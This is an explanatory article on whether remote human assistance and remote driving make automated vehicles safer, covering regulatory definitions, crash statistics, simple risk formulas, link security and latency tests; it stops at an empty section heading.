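# Can remote human control make automated vehicles safer on public roads?

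## What remote control of an automated vehicle means

Remote control of an automated vehicle means that a person outside the vehicle advises it or drives it over a wireless link. Companies that run driverless taxis, trucks and delivery robots keep office staff to do this because their vehicles still meet situations that the software cannot resolve. This complicates the main safety argument for automation, that software does not get drunk, tired or distracted. Remote staff can be tired or distracted too, and they see the road only through cameras. Whether they make the vehicle safer depends first on what they can do to it, and engineers, lawyers and operators disagree about how to describe that.

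### A request for help

Suppose a driverless truck comes to a road closure unlike those its software has handled before. The truck stops and sends a request for help, a message that asks a person in an office for advice or for someone to take over. Aurora, a US developer of self-driving trucks, gave an unusual road closure as its example of a case for human judgment. Its reply is in *Company responses to RAO letter* (2026), from the office of US Senator Markey, who had questioned seven operators about their remote staff (RAO stands for remote assistance operator).

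A remote person may answer a vehicle's question, draw a path for it, or drive it. Waymo (2024), which runs driverless taxis, describes a car that encounters an odd layout of cones at a construction site, asks which lane they close, and then works out its own way past. At Motional, another robotaxi developer, the stopped car sends a plan with its request, and the remote agent approves the plan or returns a different one, such as two lane changes in a row to get around a blocked pickup area. *A Survey on Remote Operation of Road Vehicles* (Amador, Aramrattana and Vinel, 2022) says that a vehicle facing unexpected roadworks can ask for permission to change its route or yield full control to a remote driver. Aurora told Senator Markey's office that its trucks must stay safe if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway.

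SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines most of the terms used to describe this scene. It is an engineering standard that sorts driving automation into six levels, from none (Level 0) to full (Level 5). An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the dynamic driving task without a person. That task includes steering, braking, accelerating, and watching and responding to the road from moment to moment, but not choosing the destination. Engineers design each ADS for an operational design domain, which is a set of conditions such as certain roads, speeds and weather. The closed road may lie outside that domain, or the software may fail to handle it even though it lies inside.

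An automated driving system (ADS) that cannot continue safely should bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state. The vehicle can stop in a parking bay or in the middle of a traffic lane, and the risk differs a good deal between the two. *Remote Driving* (2023), advice to the British government from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, points out that a vehicle that stops in its lane keeps clear of oncoming traffic but may be hit from behind.

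Remote control covers both remote assistance and remote driving. In remote assistance, a person answers a question or suggests a path, and the automated driving system goes on driving. In remote driving, which many engineers call teleoperation, the person steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle over a communications link. Retained control is a broader term for any arrangement that leaves a human some power over what an automated vehicle does, including one with a person in the driver's seat.

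Not everyone uses the terms this way. Kalaiyarasan, Simpson and colleagues (2021) found that companies apply them inconsistently. Their study for the British research company TRL, *Remote operation of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, drew on a literature review and 17 interviews. They use "remote control" only for continual oversight by someone who can intervene. The job is also still developing. According to Aurora's letter to Senator Markey's office, an industry consortium included guidance on training in its 2023 best practice for remote assistance. SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors*, which is devoted to training, followed in August 2026.

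Remote driving needs far more from the wireless link than remote assistance does. A remote driver sees the road only through cameras and screens, and has to build situation awareness (a grasp of what is around the vehicle, what it means and what will happen next) from pictures that arrive late. May Mobility, a US shuttle and robotaxi company, put the latency, or delay, from its vehicles to its office in Michigan at 100 to 140 milliseconds. A car at 30 miles an hour covers 1.3 to 1.9 meters in that time, before the person has reacted, and the driver's command then takes more time to travel back. The delay matters less to May Mobility's staff because they only advise, and Kalaiyarasan and colleagues argue that remote assistance should never depend on an instant response.

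### Where advice ends and driving begins

The terms "remote assistance" and "remote driving" entered J3016 in its 2021 revision. In SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), the chair of the committee behind the standard called them one of the more important changes. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) quotes the definitions. In remote assistance, a human at a distance gives a driverless vehicle "information or advice" when the ADS meets a situation it cannot manage, so that the trip can continue. In remote driving, a remote driver performs, in real time, part or all of the dynamic driving task, or the fallback when the ADS fails.

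SAE gives two examples of assistance. In one, a person sees through the vehicle's cameras that an object in the lane is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. In the other, a person supplies a new path around an unannounced construction zone. SAE classes both as assistance rather than driving, although supplying a path is much closer to driving than identifying a bag is.

The Law Commission approached the matter from the driver's end. Its working definition makes a person a driver who does any one of the following:

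- steers;
- brakes, releases a brake or accelerates;
- monitors the vehicle or the road "with a view to immediate and safety-critical intervention".

One of these is enough. English courts have long taken a similar view, and once convicted a drunk man who had released a parking brake and let a car roll 30 feet with its steering locked. The Commission set the threshold this low to avoid a gap in which a person did part of the driving but did not count as a driver. The vehicle would then not be driving itself, and nobody else would be driving it. The monitoring clause closes a similar gap noticed by the British developer Oxbotica, which imagined an operator who has no steering or brake controls but must flag obstacles that the vehicle's sensors have missed. Under the final definition, that operator is a driver.

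A remote assistant, by contrast, only advises the vehicle to perform a maneuver and does not watch it in that safety-critical way. This half of the definition drew the most criticism. Of the 28 respondents who answered the question, 15 accepted it, according to the Law Commission's *Remote driving* (2023), an analysis of responses that accompanies its advice. The RAC Foundation, a motoring research charity, agreed in principle but said that "much hinges on the interpretation of 'advise'", since advice could be plain data or could carry some degree of control. Transport for London, the capital's transport authority, wanted the definition to state at what level advice becomes driving, and to take account of how often the person intervenes and how free the ADS is to ignore the advice.

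Both had a point, as examples from other respondents showed. TRL described an assistant who tells a vehicle to go to its minimal risk condition. That is advice if the vehicle can plan a route to the roadside, but if it can only stop abruptly, the assistant has in effect pressed the brake pedal. Oxbotica argued, conversely, that even a driver in the seat of a modern car is in some sense only advising a machine, because electronics stand between the pedal and the brakes, and automatic emergency braking can act without any command. The Commission conceded that the distinction is "a matter of fact and degree" and left hard cases to the courts.

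Shi and colleagues, a group from German research institutes and industry, have since proposed a more precise test than the Commission's. They divide the work of the ADS into three stages: sensing the surroundings, planning a path, and acting through the steering, throttle and brakes. The human is assisting if the vehicle uses their input in sensing or planning, and driving if the input goes straight to the acting stage. The equipment the human uses doesn't matter. For example, a person could turn a steering wheel to show that a dark patch ahead is only a shadow, and this would be assistance as long as the software treats the movement as information about the patch. Applying the test requires access to the vehicle's software.

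Remote assistance is not necessarily safe. If an assistant declares an area drivable, the ADS may disregard an object it had already detected. Shi and colleagues warn that its collision avoidance may then fail, so someone has to watch the vehicle continuously. The British Insurance Brokers' Association gave the Commission the example of an assistant who sees flood water and tells the vehicle to drive through it. Kalaiyarasan and colleagues rated rerouting a vehicle around an obstruction as amber on a scale of green, amber and red, without accounting for any safeguards.

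Fleet operators reply that the ADS can reject a remote assistant's suggestion. Motional told Senator Markey's office that its cars will not carry out a suggested maneuver if they detect an object in the path. This protects against hazards the software recognizes, such as a cyclist who rides into the car's path. It protects less well against whatever prompted the request for help, because the software already could not interpret it. The main risk of remote assistance is therefore that the assistant gives a wrong answer. A remote driver can misjudge a scene just as badly, and also needs an uninterrupted connection to the car.

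### Three uses of remote driving

The *Remote assistance investigation report* from Senator Markey's office describes the role of remote assistants as "little-understood". The label "remote driver" is also unclear, because it covers three jobs that have little in common beyond the equipment.

During trials, a remote driver can stand in for a safety driver, who sits in the vehicle ready to take over if the ADS (or a remote driver) fails. Some automated vehicles have no driving seat. The Law Commission cites the R2X, a delivery vehicle from the US company Nuro. The US federal road safety regulator exempted it from certain vehicle standards partly because a remote operator could take over as a fallback. A remote operator in this role watches the whole trip and, under the Commission's definition, is a driver even before touching the controls. A remote driver may also be close to the vehicle.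 In one proposed British trial, the safety driver would have followed in another car, seeing the vehicle and both its sides directly but the road ahead of it only on a screen. The Commission counted that as driving beyond line of sight.

Remote recovery of a stuck automated vehicle is a much briefer job. The ADS drives until it meets something it cannot handle, a remote driver takes the vehicle past the obstacle, and the ADS resumes. Tesla allows this as a last resort at no more than 10 miles an hour, while Waymo says it uses no remote drivers. Starship, whose small delivery robots travel mostly on pavements, gave the Commission rare figures on how often each kind of help occurs. In about 14 of every 1,000 miles, a remote assistant authorized a move or pointed to a spot on a map. In about 1 of every 1,000, a person took part in the driving itself, for instance to steer around an obstacle.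 Starship argued that people who take control so seldom should not count as drivers. The low rate is good evidence of how capable the robots are, but weaker evidence about the safety of the intervention, because people intervene in the driving only where the software could not manage.

The remaining use involves no ADS. Vay in Germany and Imperium Drive in England have had remote drivers bring ordinary rental cars to customers, who then drive the cars themselves. This saves the company the cost of getting a delivery driver back to base. But if the link fails, no automated system can take over the journey. Trilvee, another British company, planned for an emergency stop in which the car switches on its hazard lights, brakes firmly and holds its course.

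Respondents to the Law Commission judged these uses very differently. The Association of British Insurers and the vehicle research center Thatcham Research would accept remote driving within narrow limits to support automated vehicles, but opposed it for manually driven cars. The law firm DAC Beachcroft called remote driving without automation "fundamentally unsafe" on public roads. The respondents were mostly predicting, because they wrote in the summer of 2022, some months before Vay received its permit to run trials in Hamburg without a safety driver.

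### Compared with what?

Concern about remote staff has grown in the United States. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports Senator Markey's call for a federal investigation and the fear that agents, some of them overseas, create serious safety risks. Operators describe the same people as an additional safeguard. Either side could be right, depending on what would have happened without the remote human. A rental car with no ADS would have had someone in the driver's seat. For an automated vehicle in front of a closed road, there are three possibilities.

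The ADS could decide without remote help. This may be less risky than it sounds, since a request for help does not prove that the ADS needed it. Waymo wrote to Senator Markey's office that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an agent answers. How deciding alone compares with getting remote help also changes as the software improves. At Motional, unusual static obstacles fell from about 90 percent of remote interactions in 2022 to about 6 percent now. An argument for remote help with parked trucks and stray cones may therefore have been sound in 2022 but be outdated now.

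The vehicle could stop and wait until the road clears or the company's field staff arrive. A stationary vehicle is unlikely to run anyone down, but it can still do harm by being in the way. How dangerous it is to wait depends on where the vehicle stands and who needs to get past. According to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026), a Waymo car blocked an ambulance after a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, when it stopped sideways across the road in the middle of a U-turn.

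Another alternative is a person on board, who sees the road directly, feels a slippery surface through the wheel and doesn't depend on a remote connection. But that person has the human weaknesses that automation is supposed to remove, and costs far more per vehicle. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. A company that gave up remote staff would be unlikely to replace them with thousands of drivers, so for most robotaxis an onboard driver is more a point of comparison than a realistic option.

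Crash statistics for whole fleets cannot show whether remote staff make an automated vehicle safer than the alternatives. Waymo reported 90 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers over its first 127 million driverless miles, but this figure compares the software and remote staff together with ordinary drivers, so it does not isolate what the staff contributed. The comparison has to be made for each request to the remote staff, taking into account the vehicle, the place and the question. It should compare the expected harm when a remote human responds with the expected harm if the ADS had decided alone, if the vehicle had stopped and waited, or if someone had been on board.

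## The argument that human control gives back the safety gain

The argument against keeping humans in control is older than the robotaxi business. Google, whose self-driving car project became Waymo, wanted to build cars without a steering wheel or pedals, and asked the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), how federal rules would apply to them. According to NHTSA's reply (2016), Google believed that its software would consistently make the best decisions for passengers and other road users, and that giving passengers controls "could be detrimental to safety" because they might try to override the software. Google's argument was about passengers, but the same reasoning applies to an employee in a remote office.

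The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Most crashes involve human error.
2. An automated driving system (ADS) removes that error, because no person is driving.
3. Any control that a human retains lets the error back in.
4. Retained control therefore gives back part of the safety gain.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. But the argument treats human error as a single quantity that automation removes and a remote human adds back. It also doesn't establish how much of the safety gain could be lost.

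### How much error automation removes

The usual evidence for the first premise is NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015), which assigns the "critical reason" for 94 percent of crashes to a driver. The critical reason is the immediate reason for the event that led to the first impact, and investigators normally chose one per crash. They assigned it to a vehicle in 2 percent of crashes and to the road or weather in another 2 percent. Investigators went to the scenes of 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007, which NHTSA weighted to represent about 2.2 million crashes nationwide. Among the drivers' errors, 41 percent were failures of recognition, such as inattention, and 33 percent were bad decisions, such as driving too fast for the conditions. Poor handling of the car made up 11 percent, and sleep and similar lapses 7 percent.

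NHTSA warns in the same document that the critical reason is neither the cause of the crash nor a finding of fault. It is often just the last failure in a chain. If a driver takes an icy, badly lit curve a little too fast, investigators may record the speed as the critical reason, although grit or a street lamp might have prevented the crash. They also inspected the vehicles only from the outside, so they could easily miss a hidden defect. According to a note for Stanford CIS (2013), a center for internet law, NHTSA officials said they deliberately avoid causal language when they discuss this figure. But Visual Expert, a website on human factors in accidents, quotes an NHTSA web page that based the promise of automated vehicles on the "critical and tragic fact" that 94 percent of serious crashes are due to human error.

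Even if human error had caused all of those crashes, an ADS would not necessarily prevent them, because software can also drive too fast or misjudge a gap. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, used more than 5,000 crashes from the same survey to estimate how many automation would prevent. Its researchers assumed that every vehicle was automated, saw better than people do and never became drunk or sleepy, but took the same risks as people. According to IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020), only about a third of the crashes would disappear. Perception errors alone accounted for 23 percent of all the crashes, and incapacitated drivers for another 10 percent. Most of the rest involved wrong predictions, poor evasive maneuvers or risky choices. Speeding, illegal maneuvers and other planning errors contributed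 to about 40 percent of all the crashes.

An industry group, Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, objected that automated vehicles would not speed or break traffic laws. Fudzilla, a technology news site, reported that the group read the IIHS data as showing that 72 percent of the crashes were avoidable. The disagreement is about how companies will program their vehicles. IIHS agreed that automated vehicles could prevent more than a third of crashes if their designers put safety ahead of speed and convenience. On either view, taking the person out of the driver's seat produces only part of the gain, and the rest depends on how the software drives.

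Waymo has since reported a much larger reduction in crashes than IIHS estimated. Through June 2026, it reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. That is 82 percent below its benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. For crashes with serious or fatal injuries, the reduction is 95 percent. Waymo bases the benchmark on police records, weights it toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and adjusts it for the roughly one in three injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. The comparison excludes freeways.

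An independent check gives a similar result for injuries. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) uses crash reports that companies filed with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024 and counts only crashes that an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 81 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68 percent fewer crashes overall. The overall figure is based on only 64 Waymo crashes, and results vary by city, from 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

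Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics object to Waymo comparing new cars full of sensors with an average fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers. The age of the cars seems to explain little of the gap. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which found 92 percent fewer injury claims for its cars than for vehicles in general and 90 percent fewer than for recent models. The benchmark should include distracted drivers if the aim is to compare automation with driving as it is now, but not if the aim is to compare it with a sober, attentive professional, who is closer to what a remote operator is supposed to be.

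Crash data by type show a limit to the second premise. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96 percent, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48 percent and now make up about half of the remaining injury crashes. An ADS replaces the driver of only one car, and people still drive most of the cars around it.

### A formula for the loss

Suppose a fleet drives itself for most of its miles and hands the rest to remote drivers. Let *r0* be the crash rate of conventional drivers, *rA* the rate of the ADS, *rH* the rate of a remote driver, and *f* the share of miles driven remotely. The crash rate of the whole fleet is then

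fleet rate = (1 − *f*) × *rA* + *f* × *rH*

With no remote driving, the safety gain would be *r0* − *rA*. Remote driving raises the fleet's rate by *f* × (*rH* − *rA*). Dividing the second quantity by the first gives

share of the gain lost = *f* × (*rH* − *rA*) / (*r0* − *rA*)

If conventional drivers have a crash rate of 1, Waymo's 82 percent reduction puts *rA* at 0.18. The other two values are assumptions: remote drivers crash twice as often per mile as conventional drivers (*rH* = 2) and drive 2 percent of the miles (*f* = 0.02). The fleet's rate is then 0.98 × 0.18 + 0.02 × 2, or about 0.216. Remote driving loses 0.02 × 1.82 / 0.82, or 4.4 percent, of the safety gain. The fleet would have 78 percent fewer crashes than conventional drivers instead of 82 percent fewer.

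The gain disappears when *f* reaches (*r0* − *rA*) / (*rH* − *rA*), which is 0.82 / 1.82, or about 0.45. Remote staff would have to drive nearly half of all miles for this to happen. The table shows how the result changes if remote drivers are safer or more dangerous than assumed.

| Remote driver's crash rate (conventional driver = 1) | Gain lost if 0.1% of miles are remote | Gain lost if 2% of miles are remote | Remote share at which the whole gain is gone |
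|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 2% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 4.4% | 45% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 12% | 17% |
| 10 | 1.2% | 24% | 8% |

Starship reported a remote share of about 0.1 percent for its delivery robots. At that share, even remote drivers who crashed ten times as often as ordinary motorists would reduce a fleet's safety gain by only about 1 percent. The argument is therefore right that human control reduces the gain whenever remote drivers are worse than the software, but the reduction is small if they seldom drive. The formula is of little use for a service with no ADS, such as Vay's delivery of rental cars. Remote staff drive every mile of the delivery, so the service improves safety only if *rH* is below *r0*.

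The value of 2 for *rH* deserves little weight. Remote staff work under conditions that no regulator could impose on motorists. Every three months, Waymo randomly tests 45 percent of its remote agents for drugs and alcohol, and it bans personal devices from their workroom, according to its letter to Senator Markey. May Mobility's agents get a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work, but Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, day or night. Rules on testing, devices and breaks address drunkenness, phone use and fatigue, which account for a good part of the human error in crash statistics. But they can't show agents what a camera misses or remove the delay on the link, so remote work removes some familiar errors and adds others. All three companies employ people to advise vehicles rather than drive them, so their rules provide little evidence of how well anyone would drive remotely.

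### Harm per request

By comparing the remote driver's rate with *rA*, the formula also assumes that the ADS could have driven the same miles as safely as it drives on average. But remote humans act mainly when the ADS is unsure, and on those stretches of road the ADS would probably do much worse than its average.

Let *rU* be the rate at which the ADS would crash if it had to drive those difficult miles alone. The remote driver then changes the fleet's rate by *f* × (*rH* − *rU*). If we assume that *rU* is 4, a remote driver with a rate of 2, on 2 percent of the miles, lowers the fleet's rate by 0.04. This is the same driver who seemed to reduce the fleet's safety gain by 4.4 percent. The driver's crash rate is far above the fleet's average of 0.18, but only because the driver gets the most difficult miles.

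Rates per mile are also a poor fit for remote assistance, in which the person drives no miles at all, and for a vehicle that could simply have stopped. It makes more sense to count requests. Let *q* be the number of requests per million miles that a human answers, *pH* the probability of harm when the human answers, and *pN* the probability of harm if the vehicle had guessed or stopped instead. Then

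change in crashes per million miles = *q* × (*pH* − *pN*)

For example, if remote staff answered 1,000 requests per million miles and 1 in every 10,000 answers led to a crash, remote assistance would add 0.1 crashes per million miles. If all of those crashes caused injuries, they would equal about 15 percent of Waymo's measured rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, but only about 3 percent of the 3.1 that its cars avoid. Whether the help makes the fleet safer depends on what the vehicle would have done without it. If the vehicle would have guessed, and 1 in 1,000 guesses led to a crash, the human would prevent 1 crash per million miles and cause 0.1. But the fleet would be safer without the help if the vehicle would have stopped somewhere quiet and only 1 in 20,000 stops led to a crash, because the human would then prevent 0.05 crashes per million miles and still cause 0.1.

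A remote assistant causes a crash only if several failures happen in a row, so as few as 1 in 10,000 requests could end in a crash even if assistants make mistakes quite often. For example, the assistant might answer 1 request in 100 wrongly, the ADS might accept 1 in 10 of the wrong answers, and 1 in 10 of those might end in a crash, which gives 1 crash per 10,000 requests. The second step is the least dependable, because the ADS cannot reliably check answers about a scene it could not interpret. If it accepted every wrong answer, remote assistance would add 1 crash per million miles, which is more than the total rate of injury crashes that Waymo's cars now have.

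A large operator could measure *pH* quickly. If 30,000 answered requests led to no harm, the operator could be 95 percent confident that *pH* was below 1 in 10,000. Waymo told Senator Markey in February 2026 that its cars drove more than 4 million miles a week. At the assumed frequency of requests, Waymo would need less than eight weeks to reach 30,000. Outsiders cannot make this calculation because the companies decline to disclose how often their vehicles get human input.

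The harm that would have occurred without a human is harder to estimate. Companies could estimate it by replaying recorded requests in simulation with the software acting alone. They already have some of the tools. Waymo trains its agents on playback of real events, and May Mobility turns badly handled interactions into simulations for coaching. The results would still depend on assumptions about how other drivers and pedestrians would have reacted.

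A crash in San Francisco shows that leaving the human out can be the more dangerous option. A Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian, who became trapped underneath. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, recounts in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* that the car alerted its remote operations center but misdiagnosed the crash and began to pull over without waiting for a reply, dragging the woman along the road. He suggests that if the car had waited, a remote operator might have looked at the cameras, missed the woman too, and told the car to pull over. Waiting would have given her a better chance, but how much better depends on what the operator could see and how long they took to look.

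### Judging the human and the machine together

The formula uses 0.18 for the ADS alone, but Waymo's crash rate covers the software and its remote staff together. Waymo says remote assistance has been part of its design from the beginning and has helped it expand safely.

The combined rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles already includes any that Waymo's remote staff caused, and it is still 82 percent lower than the rate for human drivers. Human control of Waymo's kind has therefore not come close to erasing the safety gain. But the combined rate doesn't show whether the rate without remote staff would be lower, say 0.5, or higher, say 1.5. It also provides no evidence about remote driving, which Waymo says it has never used.

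Waymo's comparison leaves out some harms. It counts crashes in which another vehicle hits a Waymo car standing in the road. But to match police data, it excludes events in which nothing touches the Waymo car, such as when another driver swerves around it and hits a wall. It also excludes near misses and delays. According to Infobae, Koopman says that such aggregate dashboards can serve as public relations because they play down rare cases and minor incidents. He has a point about rare cases, since those are when remote staff are needed, but this is no reason to doubt the overall reduction in injuries, which IIHS also found.

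Koopman expects robotaxis to need remote humans throughout this decade and probably the next, and does not think this is bad in itself. But he rejects the industry's account of those humans as helpers with no part in safety, so his position fits neither side of the dispute neatly. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, written after a Senate hearing in February 2026, he argues that the question is whether the safety of the "robotaxi+remote assistant combination" is acceptable. Waymo had told the senators that a remote assistant's answer is just one additional input to the software. Koopman replies that an accelerator pedal is also just one input to a modern car's computer, and nobody concludes that the person pressing it isn't driving.

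His test is whether the remote person's decision can hurt someone, whatever equipment that person uses. Assistants may have to read a damaged traffic signal, interpret a police officer's gestures, or decide whether a shape in the road is a person or an illusion, and a mistake in any of these tasks could kill someone. In January 2024, a Waymo car ran a red light because a remote operator gave it an incorrect command, and a moped rider with a green light fell. Nobody reported an injury, so Waymo's injury figures do not include the event.

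Any assessment of the vehicle and remote human together must also consider when the vehicle requests help. Koopman (2025), in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, argues that many robotaxi incidents happen because the software did not detect that the vehicle needed help. Two robotaxi companies have had cars drive into wet concrete at construction sites. Even a skilled remote human cannot correct an error that the software has not detected, unless someone is watching all the time. A company can reduce such errors by having its vehicles request help more often, but it then needs more staff, and trips take longer. Koopman therefore thinks it dangerous to treat a low number of requests as a sign of quality. Managers can lower that number by improving the software, but also by letting it continue without help when it is uncertain.

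This complicates the third premise, that any retained control lets human error back in. A fleet that makes fewer requests gives remote staff fewer chances to make mistakes, so the formula for harm per request would show less harm from remote human error. But if the vehicles had only stopped requesting help they still needed, the software's mistakes would cause harm instead, and nobody would connect those crashes with remote assistance. A fair test has to include the requests that a vehicle should have made but did not.

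Koopman would also hold the manufacturer responsible if a remote assistant gives bad advice, because its computer accepted the advice. If the computer can't cope, he thinks it should hand over fully to a qualified human driver, with enough time for the driver to take over. He warns against blaming individual assistants, who could end up answering for the failures of a system they did not design. Holding the manufacturer responsible would give it a reason to make the combination of computer and remote human safe, but wouldn't show how safe that combination already is.

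### Staff, waiting and a link to attack

Besides the crashes they cause, remote staff cost money, and employing them can affect safety in either direction. On Waymo's figures, each million miles that moves from conventional drivers to its cars prevents about 3.1 injury crashes. If wages for remote staff made the service expensive and kept it small, some of that benefit would be lost. If remote assistance made it possible to expand safely, as Waymo says, the benefit of the extra miles would be far larger than the 0.1 crashes per million miles in the illustration. The benefit applies only to trips that people would otherwise have made in ordinary cars. Koopman worries that competition may eventually push companies toward the cheapest labor that the rules permit.

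Waiting for a remote agent also adds risk. Waymo says its agents answer requests in "a matter of seconds" on average, but that average includes routine requests. Koopman estimates that a person who has to take over during a chaotic scene may need 45 seconds or even a minute to understand it, and longer if the cameras show it poorly. Waiting in a traffic lane becomes more dangerous when many vehicles request help at once, for instance after an earthquake or a power cut, because there are too few staff to answer them and the stopped vehicles can block fire engines and ambulances.

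A remote connection also gives attackers a way in. The formulas above leave out this risk because they multiply a rate of ordinary mistakes by a number of miles or requests. A tired operator sends one car the wrong way, but someone who broke into the control system might be able to send the same command to many cars at once. Infobae puts Waymo's fleet at about 4,000. A record with no attacks would be weak evidence of safety, because such an attack could be both very rare and very damaging.

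Companies encrypt the link and check the identity of anyone who uses it. May Mobility's system also rejects expired commands, and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, runs its communications over a private wireless network. Limiting what remote staff can do also limits what an intruder can do. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, with the steering at fixed angles. Waymo says nobody has used the tool outside training. A hacker who gained access to it could do far less damage than one who could steer and accelerate the car freely.

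Aurora, the truck developer, went further and left out remote driving. Asked about cybersecurity, Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, replied that the system does not allow remote control of steering, braking or acceleration, so neither Aurora's staff nor "external actors" can drive a truck from a distance. The truck would also reject a recommendation it assessed as unsafe. This is the best case for the original argument because the design removes the most dangerous form of retained control, and with it the remote driver's mistakes and the hijacker's chance to drive the truck. An intruder could still try to send false advice or tamper with a software update. When advice is not enough to get a truck moving again, it has to wait wherever it stopped until someone reaches it.

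## Tests of delay and lost connection in remote driving

A remote driver could get a stranded truck like Aurora's moving again, but would have to steer using video that arrives late, over a link that can fail. Researchers have studied both problems, mostly in simulators. Driving gets gradually worse as delay increases, though a remote driver can partly compensate by going slowly. If the link fails, the remote driver loses control, and the outcome depends on what the vehicle can do by itself.

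### From the camera to the brakes

Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of a remotely driven car. An onboard computer compresses the camera's video and sends it over a wireless network to the remote driver's office, where another computer decompresses it and shows it on a screen. Only then can the driver react and press the brake pedal. The command travels back over the network to the car's electronics, which pass it to the brakes. *Network Latency in Teleoperation of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Kamtam, Lu and colleagues, 2024) surveys how delays in the two directions add up, with a late picture delaying the driver's decision and a slow return trip then delaying the braking.

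The network may cause the smallest part of the video delay in remote driving. Cauchi, Solida and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis*, measured this delay in the MASA Living Lab, a test district in Modena, Italy, with its own roadside radio units. In the laboratory, they flashed a small light in front of the camera every two seconds and used a light sensor to detect when the flash appeared on the screen. The delay was usually 150 to 160 milliseconds. Sending the video from a moving car added only 2 to 3 milliseconds over the roadside units, or 18 to 20 over 5G. The camera, the compression and the screen cause nearly all of the delay, so a perfect network would save at most about 20 milliseconds.

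Cauchi and colleagues put the total one-way delay at 162 to 178 milliseconds and conclude that this is low enough for safe remote driving. But this delay exceeds the 100 to 150 milliseconds they give as the usual target for such systems, and it leaves out the time a command takes to travel back to the car.

Commands can travel much faster than video because they contain far less data. *Design, Implementation, and Empirical Validation of a Framework for Remote Car Driving* (2023) reports a test with a real car on a commercial mobile network, in which commands took an average of 25 to 32 milliseconds to cross the network and less than 1 millisecond to process at each end. The measurement ended when the command entered the car's internal wiring, so these figures exclude the time the brakes need to respond. *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) describes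 a slower system, with delays of about 300 milliseconds from a one-tenth-scale vehicle to its operator and 100 milliseconds back, or 400 for the round trip.

Delay also varies from moment to moment with network congestion, interference and the route the data takes. On test drives at about 30 km/h, Cauchi and colleagues found that 5G delivered nearly all of the video data on most streets, but only about 90 percent at some complex intersections and between tall buildings. The roadside units were more reliable within their range.

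In theory, variable delay is harder to handle than constant delay. If the car always responds a third of a second late, a driver can learn to steer that much earlier. If the delay keeps changing, the driver cannot tell which steering movement caused which movement of the car. Beech, Stanton Fraser and Gilchrist (2026), in *Visuomotor adaptation and savings to constant and varying visual feedback delays*, cite an earlier simulator experiment in which people controlled a car better with a constant delay of 358 milliseconds than with a varying delay that averaged 98 milliseconds.

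Their own experiment did not support this. Forty licensed drivers steered a simulated car along the middle of a road in four weekly sessions, half with a constant delay and half with a varying one. Both groups improved with practice, and the researchers found no significant difference between them. The evidence on steering is therefore mixed. Braking is simpler because the driver does not know when the longest possible delay might occur and so has to leave room for it.

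### What a delay of 0.3 seconds costs

In 0.3 seconds, a car travels 1.3 meters at 10 mph, 4 meters at 30 mph and 8.7 meters at 65 mph. If it takes that long in total for the picture to reach the remote driver and the command to reach the car, the car needs that much more distance to stop than it would with a driver on board. The table assumes that the driver takes 2 seconds to react and then brakes at an emergency rate of 6.5 meters per second squared. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (Brettin, Braun and colleagues, 2025) takes both values from earlier research.

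| Speed | Delay of 0.3 s (round trip) | Reaction of 2 s | Braking | Total | Energy of the moving car (10 mph = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 1.3 m | 8.9 m | 1.5 m | 12 m | 1 |
| 30 mph | 4.0 m | 26.8 m | 13.8 m | 45 m | 9 |
| 65 mph | 8.7 m | 58.1 m | 65.0 m | 132 m | 42 |

The delay makes up only 7 to 11 percent of the total, and a tired driver in the car could easily lose more than that. But those extra meters come at the end of the stop, where they can turn a near miss into a collision. Suppose an onboard driver would stop just short of the pedestrian. A remote driver who reacts equally fast starts braking 0.3 seconds later, and the car reaches the pedestrian while it is still moving. Its speed at that point is

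impact speed = √(2 × braking rate × distance lost to delay)

A car that had been going 10 mph would hit the pedestrian at about 9 mph, since it would hardly have begun to brake. From 30 mph the impact speed would be about 16 mph, and from 65 mph about 24 mph. Impact energy grows with the square of speed, so the collision from 65 mph would have 6.5 times the energy of the one from 10 mph. If the remote driver did not brake at all because the screen never showed the pedestrian clearly, it would have 42 times the energy.

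Driving slowly reduces both how far the car travels during the delay and the harm if it hits something, but even a car at 9 mph can knock someone down.

### What people do when the picture is late

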